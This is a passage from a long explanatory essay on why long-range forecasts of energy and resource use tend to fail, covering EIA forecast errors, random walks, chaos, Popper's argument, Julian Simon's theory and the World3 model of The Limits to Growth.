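# Why long-range projections of resource use tend to fail

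## Resource projections and the processes behind them

Governments, companies and research institutes regularly project how much energy, metal, water or fuel a country will use decades from now, and at what price. *United States energy through the year 2000* (Dupree and West, 1972), the last official American forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, projected that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The country actually used 103 exajoules that year, according to *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-term American energy forecasts.

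Compounding accounts for much of the size of this error. Dupree and West expected growth of 3.6% a year, but growth of a little over 1% a year from the same starting point would have led to the true figure. Over 28 years, that difference in rates doubles the total. *How to Think About Our Environmental Future*, a Breakthrough Institute essay on environmental forecasting, lists compounding as a general reason why predictions go wrong, along with unexpected events that disrupt steady trends.

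But compounding does not explain why the rate was wrong. The embargo may have been impossible to foresee, the method may have been poor, or the forecasters may have had reasons to want a high number. Or something about energy use itself may make any estimate 28 years out unreliable. This last explanation is the most ambitious, because it would also cover metals, water and prices, and would apply to future projections as well as past ones.

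### Use, stock and price

The amount of energy a country uses in a year changes slowly, because cars, furnaces and factories cost a lot and last a long time. Nothing similar keeps prices steady. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency that produces the main American energy projections, has compared its yearly outlooks since 1994 with what happened. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* (2018) found that the projections were off by an average of 8.2% for total energy use and 41.5% for the inflation-adjusted price of imported crude oil. Most of those projections looked ahead well under two decades, so the comparisons are stronger evidence that prices are harder to project than quantities, and weaker evidence of how large long-range errors will be.

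Percentages treat price errors in the two directions unequally, because a price can rise by 200% but cannot fall by more than 100%. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) therefore measures price errors in logarithms, so that projecting twice the actual price counts as the same size of error as projecting half of it.

Projections of resource use depend on how much of a resource people can extract at a price buyers will pay. That amount changes, so forecasters can't calculate it just by subtracting past use from a fixed stock. From about 2008, American gas companies drilled longer horizontal wells and fractured the rock more effectively. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), gas output in some years then exceeded even the projections that assumed unusually abundant supply.

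In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons predicted England's eventual decline from the known size of its coal deposits, without accounting for oil. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study, projected collapse partly because it assumed fixed stocks of fuel. Its critics replied that a model without substitution or new technology must predict trouble as the stocks run out, and Craig and colleagues report that the tendency to collapse disappeared once modellers allowed for both. The study is still disputed, though. Deposits are finite, and the pace of innovation is not guaranteed.

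### Projection and forecast

A projection is a calculation of what would happen if stated assumptions held, for example that laws stay as they are. A forecast is a best estimate of what will happen, allowing for every change, including new laws. EIA's administrator describes the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) as "not a set of predictions", and the report warns readers not to regard its baseline case as the most likely one.

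Dupree and West could make the same defence. Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, described their figure as a forecast of demand "based on conditions existing in 1972", and conditions changed. The defence is fair but rather convenient. Planners who need one number use the central projection as a forecast, and Kaack and colleagues knowingly do the same when they evaluate EIA's record.

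The assumption of unchanged laws also biases projections. New American laws have generally lowered energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, so an outlook that assumes no new laws tends to overestimate it. In the 2018 review, 84.4% of energy intensity projections were too high. The same assumption led EIA to underestimate wind and solar power, because its model let tax credits expire on schedule while Congress kept extending them. Some of the recorded errors therefore result from how the projections were designed, and are not evidence about whether large systems are predictable.

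### Who makes projections, and for what

EIA publishes its outlook because a statute requires it to. Federal, state and local governments, manufacturers and trade associations all use its figures. EIA's projections and those of the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich oil-importing countries, are the most influential. Oil companies such as Shell, ExxonMobil and Statoil (now Equinor) also publish their own. The projections look so far ahead because energy assets have long lives and can take decades to plan and build, as Bloomberg News noted in *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021). A decision to build a power station, or even to insulate a house, rests on some assumption about future energy prices.

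Craig and colleagues illustrate the effects of such assumptions with a 1962 US Atomic Energy Commission report, which projected steep growth in electricity demand and was designed to sell nuclear plants. Utilities subsidised early nuclear orders, often with government help. Demand growth slowed after the oil shocks, the predicted fall in the cost of nuclear plants did not happen, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped.

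California's energy commission correctly expected growth in electricity use to slow. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, and the commission reasoned that such a saturated market could not keep growing as before. Its analysis contributed to efficiency laws, and utilities cancelled many of the power plants they had on order.

### Six terms for how a series moves

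A series is *stationary* if its statistical properties, such as its average and spread, do not change over time. Suppose a river's annual flow always has an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, and each year's flow is independent of the last. Even after a year of 130, the best forecast is 100 for both next year and a year three decades away, and old data are as useful as new data. Most statistical forecasting methods assume that some transformation will make a series roughly stationary, according to *Stationarity and differencing*, part of a Duke University guide to the subject. A forecaster's past errors also show how large future ones will be only if the errors are stationary. Kaack and colleagues doubt that EIA's errors are stationary, because its models, the technology, the markets and the rules all keep changing.

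In a *random walk*, the next value is the present value plus an unpredictable step. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, adds the usual condition that the steps are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. For example, a price might start at $50 and change with a yearly coin toss, rising $5 on heads and falling $5 on tails. Only luck can undo a run of heads. The best forecast at every horizon is today's $50, which forecasters call a persistence forecast, but its likely error grows with the square root of the time, so the standard deviation is $5 after a year and $25 after 25 years.

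Kaack and colleagues tested outlooks from 2003 to 2014 and found that persistence, which assumes a quantity will stay at its latest value, came closer than EIA's central case for 10 of 18 quantities. They attribute this to changes in trends during the period that favoured persistence, and the result does not show that energy use is a random walk.

*Drift* is the average step of a random walk. If heads adds $6 and tails removes $4, the drift is $1 a year. After 25 years the expected price is $75, but the standard deviation is still $25, and about one run in nine ends below the starting price. Drift can therefore be hard to detect even in a price that has moved a long way. In *Understanding Crude Oil Prices* (2008), the economist James Hamilton examined the real price of oil from 1970 to early 2008, a period in which it rose more than fivefold, or about 1.12% a quarter. His tests could not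 distinguish that rise from a random walk with no drift. The journal version of the paper points out that a price that follows such a walk could as easily have fallen by a comparable amount.

Failing to detect a drift does not show that there is none, and economists disagree about whether oil prices follow a random walk at all. Ron Alquist, Lutz Kilian and Robert Vigfusson reject a random walk for both the nominal and the real price in a Bank of Canada paper, which Central Banking summarised in *Oil prices do not follow random walk*.

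*Volatility* is the standard deviation of the yearly steps, which is $5 in both coin games. For real series, percentage steps (strictly, steps in logarithms) are more natural, since a price cannot drop below zero. Suppose energy use has a volatility of 2% a year and a fuel price has a volatility of 20%. After 25 years of random steps, one standard deviation is about 10% for energy use and a factor of about 2.7, up or down, for the price.

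*Chaos* is deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. "Deterministic" means that the present state fixes the next one exactly and chance plays no part. Boeing (2016), in *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, explains it with the logistic map, a one-line model of a population:

next value = r × present value × (1 − present value)

Each value is the population as a share of the largest possible population, and r is a growth rate. With r at 3.9, a series that starts at 0.5 continues 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and so on. A second series that starts at 0.50001 looks identical for about 30 steps, but by the 40th the two have little in common. Because the gap multiplies at each step, measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the projection by only a handful of steps.

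Boeing also plots the map, with r at 3.99, on the same chart as a series of random numbers. Both lines jump up and down without a visible pattern and are hard to tell apart. Plotting each value against the next makes the difference clear, because the map's points all lie on a single arch while the random points scatter everywhere.

*Randomness, chaos, and structure* (Atay, Jalan and Jost, 2007) distinguishes chaotic series from random ones using symbolic dynamics, a technique that replaces numbers with symbols and studies the order in which the symbols appear. Order alone can be enough to tell them apart. For example, the logistic map at Boeing's setting never falls twice in a row, whereas independent random numbers do so in one out of six sets of three successive values. Because the chaotic series is deterministic, someone who discovered its rule could predict the next few values almost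 perfectly, but could not predict the fortieth at all. Nobody could predict even the next few values of the random series that well.

A *structural break* is a lasting change in the relations or averages that a model takes as fixed. For several decades before 1973, American energy use rose in step with economic output, so a forecaster who expected 2.2% annual economic growth would have expected energy use to grow at a similar rate. According to the EIA, the economy did grow by 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025, but energy use fell by 0.1% a year. Breaks can also affect how a series fluctuates. Dvir and Rogoff found in *Three Epochs of Oil* that the volatility of the oil price, and how long its movements persist, changed across three periods between 1861 and 2008.

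### The argument and its disputed premises

With these terms, the explanation from the nature of the process becomes an argument that one can test:

1. Resource use and resource prices come from a large system of households, firms, governments, machines and weather, and the system itself keeps changing.
2. Such a system does not come back close to an earlier state within any time useful to a forecaster.
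3. Patterns in its past are therefore weak guides to its future.
4. So projections over two decades or more often miss badly, and short exceptions to long trends are common.

Few people dispute that the system is large and changing. Craig and colleagues write that, apart from physical laws, "there is nothing static in the economy". They use a test from the analysts Hodges and Dewar, who hold that we can have high confidence in a model only if the thing it describes keeps the same structure over time and under conditions the model leaves out. Long-range energy use fails this test, unlike satellite orbits. It is less clear whether a large system ever returns close to an earlier state. The answer depends on how many quantities are needed to describe the state and how close the system must come to count as having returned.

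The sharpest disagreement is over whether a quantity's past is a weak guide to its future because the quantity does not repeat. A quantity that grows by exactly 2% a year never returns to an old value, yet it is easy to predict. The logistic map keeps returning close to earlier values, but long-range prediction of it fails. Failure to repeat is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a series to be unpredictable. A defender of the argument can answer that in an economy the growth rate itself can change, as the link between energy and output did after 1973. An opponent can point to the Sacramento air conditioners, where someone foresaw the change by counting households.

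The two claims in the conclusion need separate support. Short exceptions can occur without a large or changing system. The coin game with a drift of $1 a year has a fixed rule and an upward trend, but its price still falls in half of all years. Long misses could come from bias. Unpredictability alone should make projections too high about as often as too low, but 82.1% of the projections of total energy use in EIA's 2018 review were too high. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler says that errors in long-term energy forecasts in general "are not random" and are usually in the same direction.

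Counting the errors on each side exaggerates the evidence for a consistent bias, because each year's outlook covers mostly the same future years as the one before, and one surprise, such as the 2008 financial crisis, can put a whole batch of errors on the same side. Kaack and colleagues tried to correct for bias by shifting each projection by the median of EIA's past errors. For most of the quantities, the shifted projections were less accurate than the originals.

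## The case that distant resource use cannot be predicted accurately

Sceptics about long-range forecasting would have expected that correction to fail. If the economy keeps changing, past errors come from an economy that no longer exists and are little help in predicting future ones. Better data and larger computers would not help much either, because the difficulty comes from changes in the economy rather than from the forecaster's tools.

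### Four conditions for a trustworthy model

The most careful version of this view comes from military analysis. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worked with computer models of battles that nobody could check against a real battle. Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, a 1992 RAND report with military sponsors, asked when a model's predictions deserve high confidence. Craig and colleagues list their four conditions, which concern the situation that the model describes:

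1. People can observe it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. It allows people to collect ample and accurate data.

"Structure" here means the relations between quantities. Suppose drivers buy 3% less petrol whenever the price rises by 10%. That relation is part of the structure, and it can stay the same even when the price swings widely. It changes if a 10% rise starts to cut sales by 6%, perhaps because drivers can now buy electric cars.

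A satellite orbit meets all four conditions. Radar stations can measure the satellite's position as often as needed. Gravity will work the same way in 2050, regardless of elections or fuel prices. Satellite navigation in phones relies on gravity staying the same.

Even satellite orbits do not fully meet the four conditions. A satellite in low orbit meets some air, and the amount varies with the Sun's activity, so operators have to keep updating their predictions. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of any natural system, because natural systems are never closed to outside influences. It is therefore more useful to ask how closely a system meets the four conditions than whether it meets them all.

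National energy use meets the first condition, since meters and fuel sales records track it. It mostly meets the fourth, although companies keep some data private. Forecasts that look 25 years ahead are harder to test, because the years from 1950 to 2025 contain only three 25-year periods that do not overlap.

Resource use fails the second condition. The standard example is the link between energy use and economic output, which broke after 1973, but a 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson is more revealing. They overestimated American energy use in 2000 by more than 60%, even though their assumed prices for oil and electricity turned out about right. Later analysts found that forecasts of this type gave the right total only with energy prices several times higher than the real ones, so wrong price assumptions cannot explain the error. They blamed the models' failure to represent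 innovation that the economy itself brings about. This diagnosis is more hopeful than the sceptics', because modellers can try to fix the problem.

Energy use also fails the third condition. The old relation between energy use and output held while imported oil was cheap. Trend lines did not account for this, and the relation ended soon after cheap imported oil did. Policy causes a similar problem. To predict the effect of a new tax, a modeller has to rely on habits that people formed without it, and the tax may change those habits.

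Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, ranks modellers' situations by how much they know. In the worst case they have no evidence, and he calls the modelling "theology". In the next they have some evidence, but can be specific only by assuming a precision they lack. In the third they know how the variables are related but not the exact numbers, and in the best case they know both. Hodges had never seen the best case in policy analysis. He also complained that many modellers write as if only the numbers were uncertain. An energy forecaster does this by publishing high, middle and low cases that vary the oil price and economic growth but keep every relation in the model the same.

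### The price of soybean oil

Jonathan Koomey, one of Craig's co-authors, applies these conditions to economic systems in general. In *My webinar for DOE + EPA today* (2016), he argues that predictions can be accurate when a system's structure is consistent and no surprises occur, but that virtually no economic system meets either requirement. He developed this argument from *Is accurate forecasting of economic systems possible?*, an article he wrote with Irene Scher about the price of soybean oil.

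Scher and Koomey examined an official forecast of the price of diesel fuel made from soybean oil. The forecast, from Radich's *Biodiesel Performance, Costs, and Use*, a paper for EIA, took a simple relation between the demand for soybean oil and its price and extended it into the future. Scher and Koomey found that this relation explained little of the price swings that followed. Changes in market structure and new trading behaviour explained them better.

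A fuel market can break such a relation. If diesel sells for $3 a gallon and turning a gallon of soybean oil into fuel costs 50 cents, a fuel maker will pay up to $2.50 for the oil. If diesel rises to $4, the fuel maker will pay up to $3.50, even though the harvest and the demand from cooks have not changed. A relation estimated when hardly anyone burned soybean oil does not include the price of diesel.

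Some economists draw the opposite lesson from the same years. An article in Choices, a magazine of the American agricultural economists' association, treated the new link between oil prices and the energy value of crops as a test of economic theory, and concluded that the theory had passed "with flying colors". Someone who asked what soybean oil was worth as fuel could have foreseen the link, but would still have needed the future price of petroleum to forecast the price of soybean oil. The case is strong evidence against extrapolating from one fitted relation but much weaker evidence against forecasting in general, and it covers only one commodity over a few years.

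### Smil's case against long-range forecasts

Vaclav Smil, an energy scholar at the University of Manitoba, titled a chapter of his 2003 book *Energy at the Crossroads* "Against Forecasting". As Nikiforuk (2013) summarises the reasoning in *Why Energy Experts Get Things Wrong So Often*, energy systems are so large and complex that political events, economic disasters, new technologies or policy changes can quickly alter their course. Smil makes only one prediction, that people will spend more time and money "on playing the future game", mostly with wrong results.

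His evidence is historical. In an essay that the German site Achgut quotes, he recalls that promoters of nuclear power in the early 1970s promised that fission would supply all American electricity by 2000. They also promised that breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they start with, would by then be replacing the first generation of reactors. In another essay, which the blog Farnam Street quotes, he compares the search for new energy to a project in *Gulliver's Travels*, in which an inventor has spent eight years trying to extract sunbeams from cucumbers and expects to succeed in eight more.

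Cesare Marchetti's model is a better test, because it was based on a pattern in the historical record rather than a sales pitch. In the 1970s he argued that energy sources replace one another in an orderly sequence, "as though the system had a schedule, will and a clock". Because coal had displaced wood, he reasoned that nuclear power, gas and solar power would displace oil. Four decades later, Nikiforuk reports, the world was still burning oil, coal and gas in fairly equal proportions.

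Smil stated his view in the title of a 2008 letter to *Nature*, *Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales*. In a passage reprinted on the blog MasterResource, he makes a long-range forecast himself. He expects energy use to keep unfolding in "a world of profound uncertainty", and calls this a constant that will last for decades.

Most of these examples concern which technology would win, and a forecaster could be wrong about breeder reactors but right about total electricity use. Greggio and Mafféï's argument covers totals too. They regard long-term energy forecasts as "doomed to fail" because demand depends on population, economic growth, productivity and efficiency, which are unknowable that far ahead. Small errors in such inputs multiply. If a forecaster overestimates population, output per person and energy per unit of output by 15% each, the total comes out 52% too high.

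The economist John Kay suspects that oil price forecasters add hardly any information. According to Kay, they always expect the price to return to its long-term average within a year or two and then rise steadily. Forecasts made over a decade earlier of the price at the time Kay was writing ranged from below $30 to above $100, depending mainly on whether oil was cheap or expensive when people made them.

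### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Smil argues from experience, whereas the philosopher Karl Popper thought that logic was enough. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) begins with three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

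Masrani quotes Popper's argument at length in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* to attack longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future. Popper considered the second step, that we cannot predict future knowledge, decisive. Someone who in 1970 could have written down today's methods of drilling for gas would already have had those methods, so they would not have been future knowledge.

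This reasoning shows only that nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance. A company with a thousand research projects can still reasonably expect some of them to succeed without knowing which. The timing of discoveries is harder to predict. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, EIA often points out that nobody can predict when technological breakthroughs will come or how fast people will adopt them. The center adds that Congress bars the agency from assuming more than evolutionary change. Leaving breakthroughs out may be prudent, but anyone who reads the projection as a forecast is then assuming that none will come.

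The first step is true of history as a whole, but it matters more for some resources than for others. New knowledge transformed American gas output within a few years. In Sacramento, however, demand for air conditioning levelled off because nearly every household already had it, and forecasters could have expected this without foreseeing any invention.

Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them. He allowed predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and a projection is this kind of prediction.

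Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of inventions at any horizon, but it rules out forecasts of quantities, such as energy use, only as far as inventions affect them. The size of that effect is partly a matter of engineering. Suppose that unforeseen inventions could change a country's energy use by at most 15% within 20 years, because most of the buildings and power stations that will be in use then already exist. Popper's argument would then limit the precision of a 20-year forecast without ruling it out. Hardly anyone could defend such a bound for a forecast covering a century.

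Masrani adds Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Astronomers can give a date for the next return of Halley's Comet because they rely on laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas a trend can stop. The energy analyst Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of American energy used to generate electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, and he projected from this trend that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share that year was 33%. At the same growth rate, the projected share would pass 100% in about 2027, so anyone could have known that the trend had to end, though not when.

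The researcher Max Daniel objects to Masrani that social and economic development is what Popper calls unpredictable, yet nobody concludes from this that planning is pointless. He also points to climate projections, which reach decades ahead. Masrani answers that those rest on physical laws. But future warming also depends on how much fuel people burn. Craig and colleagues report that work for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggested that future emissions were more uncertain than the warming each unit of emissions would cause, which would make energy use the less predictable part of a climate projection.

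### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike satellites, people can respond to predictions about their future. A warning of shortage can lead them to prevent it, in which case the prediction turns out wrong because the warning worked. Craig and colleagues suggest that this may be the most interesting way for a model to fail.

A published forecast can change the resource use it predicts. Suppose a country would use 150 units of energy in 2050 if nobody published a forecast, but worried consumers and lawmakers cut use by half a unit for every unit above 100 in a published forecast. A forecast of 150 then leads to actual use of 125. Someone who scores the forecast later finds an error of 25, although the forecaster correctly predicted what the country would have used without the forecast. The scorer cannot distinguish this from a bad forecast that nobody read in a country that was always going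 to use 125.

Accurate forecasting is still logically possible when people react in this way. In the example, a published forecast of 133 comes true because the reaction cuts use by about 17. But the forecaster has to know in advance how strongly people will react, and that is the kind of fact about human behaviour that fails Hodges and Dewar's second condition.

Forecasters can easily abuse the excuse that a predicted shortage never came because their warning prevented it. Interviews with people involved in American energy policy found that some forecasts from the 1970s influenced it. But oil became much more expensive in that decade regardless of the forecasts, and high prices would have reduced demand without them. A forecaster who claims credit for preventing a shortage needs evidence that people acted on the forecast.

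Influence is a poor measure of a forecast's quality. When nearly 200 energy experts graded studies from the period in a survey, a study's influence had little to do with its quality. The experts' grades for quality also depended heavily on their own views. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, gave the lowest grade for analysis to Amory Lovins's study of a low-energy future, while reformers gave it an A minus.

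A forecaster may have good reason to publish a number that will probably be too high. If underestimating demand is three times as harmful per unit as overestimating it, the best single figure is one with a 75% chance of exceeding the outcome. *The Rationality Of EIA Forecasts Under Symmetric and Asymmetric Loss* (Auffhammer, 2005) found strong evidence that EIA's errors fit this sort of unequal harm for fuel prices, gas consumption and energy intensity. The errors alone cannot show whether EIA intended this, so a one-sided record is weaker evidence of incompetence than it looks.

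### Totals and probabilities

The main reply to the sceptics is that totals may be predictable even if the sceptics are mostly right about details. An insurer does not know which houses will burn down, but can set premiums because the share that burns each year is fairly steady. Similarly, a forecaster might know little about any household or invention and still predict a country's total energy use, or at least give sensible odds.

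Totals do have an advantage. Adding up many users cancels errors, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

error of the total = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose a projection adds up the resource use of a million equally large households, with a typical error of 50% for each. If the errors are uncorrelated, the total is typically off by only 0.05%. If the correlation between them is just 0.04, the typical error of the total is 10%, and adding more households barely reduces it. An oil embargo or a recession affects everyone at once, so the errors that matter most over long horizons do not cancel.

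A forecast may also get total demand right and miss what people most need to know. California had numerous power cuts in 2000 and 2001. The state energy commission's forecasts since 1988 had generally been within 5% of peak demand, and usually too high, yet many people blamed it for failing to foresee the growth in demand. Almost nobody had expected the combination of a dry winter that reduced hydroelectric imports, many power plants out of service at once, and market rules that suppliers could exploit.

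Giving odds avoids pretending to know a single figure, but it still depends on the four conditions in another form. Just as the insurer relies on a steady rate of fires, a forecaster who gives a 90% range relies on the causes of error staying similar. Craig and colleagues add that experts usually cannot judge the probability that their model has missed some crucial factor. *The Economics of Mitigating Climate Change* (2014) calls many of the uncertainties about costs over the next century "deep", meaning that research today cannot resolve them. These are good reasons to distrust precise odds, but a planner can still learn more from a rough, very wide range than from a single projection.

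Physical limits are more reliable than estimated probabilities, but they are often too broad to make projections more precise. A 1963 study of American resources took account of the laws of thermodynamics, but these hardly narrowed its projections because most energy technologies were still far from the limits those laws set.

Sceptics still see value in planning. In *Moving beyond benefit-cost analysis of climate change*, Koomey proposes that governments choose a limit on warming, work out the emissions it allows, compare the costs of the options available now and change course as results come in. Hodges shows that even a model known to be wrong can support a decision if the direction of its error is clear. US Air Force models assumed that aircraft parts fail more predictably than they do. If a flexible supply system beats a rigid one under that assumption, it should do even better with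 real failures. Similarly, a homeowner can decide to insulate without forecasting fuel prices if the insulation pays for itself at the lowest price anyone considers plausible.

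## The case that the long-run direction can be known

A planner who cannot know the price of copper in 30 years may still want to know whether it will be higher or lower than today's. Two camps think they can tell, but they disagree. The economist Julian Simon and his followers expect resources to keep getting cheaper. Jevons and *The Limits to Growth* argued that growth in resource use would run into limits and end, probably badly. Both camps believe the long-run direction follows from how the economy works, and they treat departures of a few years as noise.

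### Why Simon expected resources to get cheaper

Simon measured scarcity by price, and above all by price relative to wages. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying electricity, so what matters to them is how long they must work to pay for that service. In *The Ultimate Resource*, his best-known book, Simon explains why the price should fall in the long run:

1. Growing population and income raise the demand for a resource, and its price goes up.
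2. The higher price gives inventors and businesses a reason to look for new deposits, better methods and substitutes.
3. Most of them fail, at their own expense, but eventually some succeed.
4. The price ends up lower than it was before the shortage.

The first three steps are ordinary economics, but the last is a much bolder claim. Suppose copper costs $4 a pound, rising demand pushes it to $6, and someone finds a way to do the same job with another metal for the equivalent of $5. The price then settles near $5, which is still more than $4. It falls below $4 only if people find something nobody knew about before, or if the new method keeps getting cheaper with practice. Simon thought this usually happens, because people develop knowledge in response to need and keep it after the shortage has passed.

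Iron is an example of this search. According to Econlib, an online economics library, the world's estimated iron reserves were 19 billion tonnes in 1950. Over the next 30 years people smelted 11 billion tonnes from them, yet reserves had grown to 93 billion tonnes by 1980 and an estimated 200 billion by 2024. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit. In *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*, a chapter of the same book, Simon compares them to a shop's inventory, which often grows as sales grow. Dividing reserves by yearly use is therefore a poor way to predict when a metal will run out. But growing reserves do not show that iron became cheaper, which is what the fourth step requires.

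Simon's followers cite prices as evidence for this. In *Luck or insight?*, a paper on Simon's 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich about metal prices, Pooley and Tupy (2020) calculated the "time price" of five metals, meaning the working time needed to buy them. It fell by 87.2% between 1900 and 2019, or about 1.7% a year. But a time price also falls when wages rise. If real hourly incomes had grown nearly eightfold while the real price of metals stayed the same, the time price would have fallen just as far. The figure therefore shows that metals became much more affordable, but not that they became easier to produce. Simon did have separate evidence on that point. He reported that copper had also fallen in price relative to other consumer goods since 1800.

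### What the mechanism assumes

In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the book's first chapter, Simon gives a rule for forecasting from a past trend. The forecaster first asks whether there is any convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past, going back as far as the data allow. If there is none, the forecaster asks whether the trend has a reasonable explanation. If the explanation is solid or the data are overwhelming, the forecaster extends the trend.

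Simon added that past and future must belong to "the same statistical universe". This condition is close to the constancy of structure that Hodges and Dewar required, and sceptics deny that economies have it. Simon replied that two forces matter most for raw-material prices. Miners move from richer to poorer ores, which raises costs, and technology improves, which has more than offset that rise. He saw technological progress speeding up, so he expected costs to fall faster if the future differed from the past.

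The mechanism also depends on people being free to respond to prices. Simon thought it worked best under secure property and economic liberty, and worst where governments fixed prices. It works less well for pollution, because factories don't have to buy the clean air they use up. In *Does Doom Loom?*, a 1984 essay in Reason magazine, Simon admitted there was room to wonder whether societies had yet found reliable ways to deal with pollution.

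In the same essay, Simon made a broader argument from evolution, that humanity would have died out long ago if people had not created more resources than they used up. But survival so far cannot rule out a later collapse, because every society that collapsed had survived until then. Simon accepted that logic could not rule out a turning point, and noted that many long trends do reverse, such as the trend in the number of horses in the United States.

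A price that kept rising relative to wages would count against Simon's theory, but he never stated how long it would have to rise. The theory allows for frequent temporary upturns, so even a decade of rising prices is compatible with it. The conclusion can also depend on the period studied. In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade fitted curves to commodity prices from about 1870 to 1978 and concluded that non-renewable resources were becoming scarce. Simon replied that prices up to 1993, with earlier ones added where available, would lead to the opposite conclusion. But if 15 more years can reverse a conclusion drawn from a century of prices, Simon's own trend is less secure too.

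Simon offered a testable version of his claim. In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 article for physicists, he offered to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve. His opponent could choose the trend, the country and the year.

### Jevons and the arithmetic of growth

Kay reports that Jevons started from British coal use of 80 million tonnes a year and expected the country to need 500 million in 1911 and, on unchanged policies, perhaps 2.5 billion in 1961. These figures imply growth of roughly 3.5% a year for a century. Jevons concluded that Britain would not be able to meet these needs. William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, spent much of a budget speech praising Jevons's work and acting on its recommendations.

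Coal use peaked at 300 million tonnes in 1913 and had fallen to 200 million by 1961, less than a tenth of Jevons's figure. Growth had stopped, but not because Britain had run out of energy. Jevons had considered some alternatives to coal. He knew that American inventors hoped to run steam engines on petroleum, but he thought petroleum came only from coal. He also imagined people capturing the energy of sunbeams, and worried that England would then struggle to compete.

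His argument gets most of its force from compound growth. Suppose a country has enough of a mineral to last 100 years at its present rate of use, but use grows by 3% a year. If growth is continuous, the total used after T years, counted in years of present use, is (e^(gT) − 1)/g, where g is the growth rate. Setting this equal to the stock and solving for T gives:

years until exhaustion = ln(1 + g × s) / g

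Here s is the number of years the stock would last at present use, and ln is the natural logarithm. With s at 100 and g at 0.03, the stock would last ln(4)/0.03, or about 46 years. A stock five times as large would last only twice as long, about 92 years.

*The Limits to Growth* contains a table of such calculations. Chromium reserves would last 420 years at constant use, 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year, and 154 years if use grew at that rate and reserves were five times larger. For petroleum, with use growing by 3.9% a year, the three figures were 31, 20 and 50 years. For gold, at 4.1%, they were 11, 9 and 29. Counting from 1972, gold would have run out around 2001 and petroleum around 2022 even with five times the reserves, but neither did. The formula is correct, but the table held reserves and growth rates fixed, while companies kept finding more reserves and the growth of oil use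 slowed.

The formula also shows that whether use rises or falls can matter more than the size of the stock. If use of the mineral fell by 1% a year, all future use would total no more than 100 years' worth at the present rate, so the stock that lasts 46 years under 3% growth would never run out.

### How a fixed stock leads to overshoot

*The Limits to Growth* put this arithmetic into a model of the world economy. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group that commissioned the study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their model, World3, runs from 1900 to 2100.

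World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth*, consists of stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of people or the tonnes of ore in the ground. Flows, such as births or mining, raise or lower it. A feedback loop exists when a stock influences its own flows. The model tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build more factories.

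The model treats all minerals and fuels as a single stock. The modellers assumed enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, and also tried ten times as much. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the original stock has gone. That share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when only a quarter of the stock is left.

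Compound growth makes this change abrupt. If use grew by 4% a year, a stock that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use would be half gone after 45 years and three-quarters gone less than nine years later. An economy that had grown for generations on cheap materials would have less than a decade to adapt. Capital that goes into mines and wells cannot replace worn-out factories, so industry starts to shrink. Farming depends on industry, so food production also falls, and eventually the death rate rises.

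The modellers call this pattern overshoot and collapse. The economy overshoots because it builds more capital than the remaining resources can support before rising costs slow it down. Growth could level off at a limit on farmland, since well-kept land can produce food every year, but a fixed stock eventually runs out at any constant rate of use. Stopping population growth does not prevent the collapse. In one run, *The Limits to Growth* holds population constant after 1975, but industrial capital keeps growing until resource depletion brings down the industrial system.

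Delays make overshoot worse, because a society that acts only once it sees the harm will see it grow before it shrinks. The book's example is DDT, a pesticide that builds up in fish. If farmers had begun to phase it out in 1970 and stopped using it by 2000, the amount in fish would still have risen for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995.

### Substitution and the speed of innovation

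The economists Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected that World3 had no price mechanism. They argued that rising prices would encourage people to use substitutes and develop new technology, as in Simon's first three steps. Craig and colleagues report that allowing for substitutes and new technology did remove the collapse.

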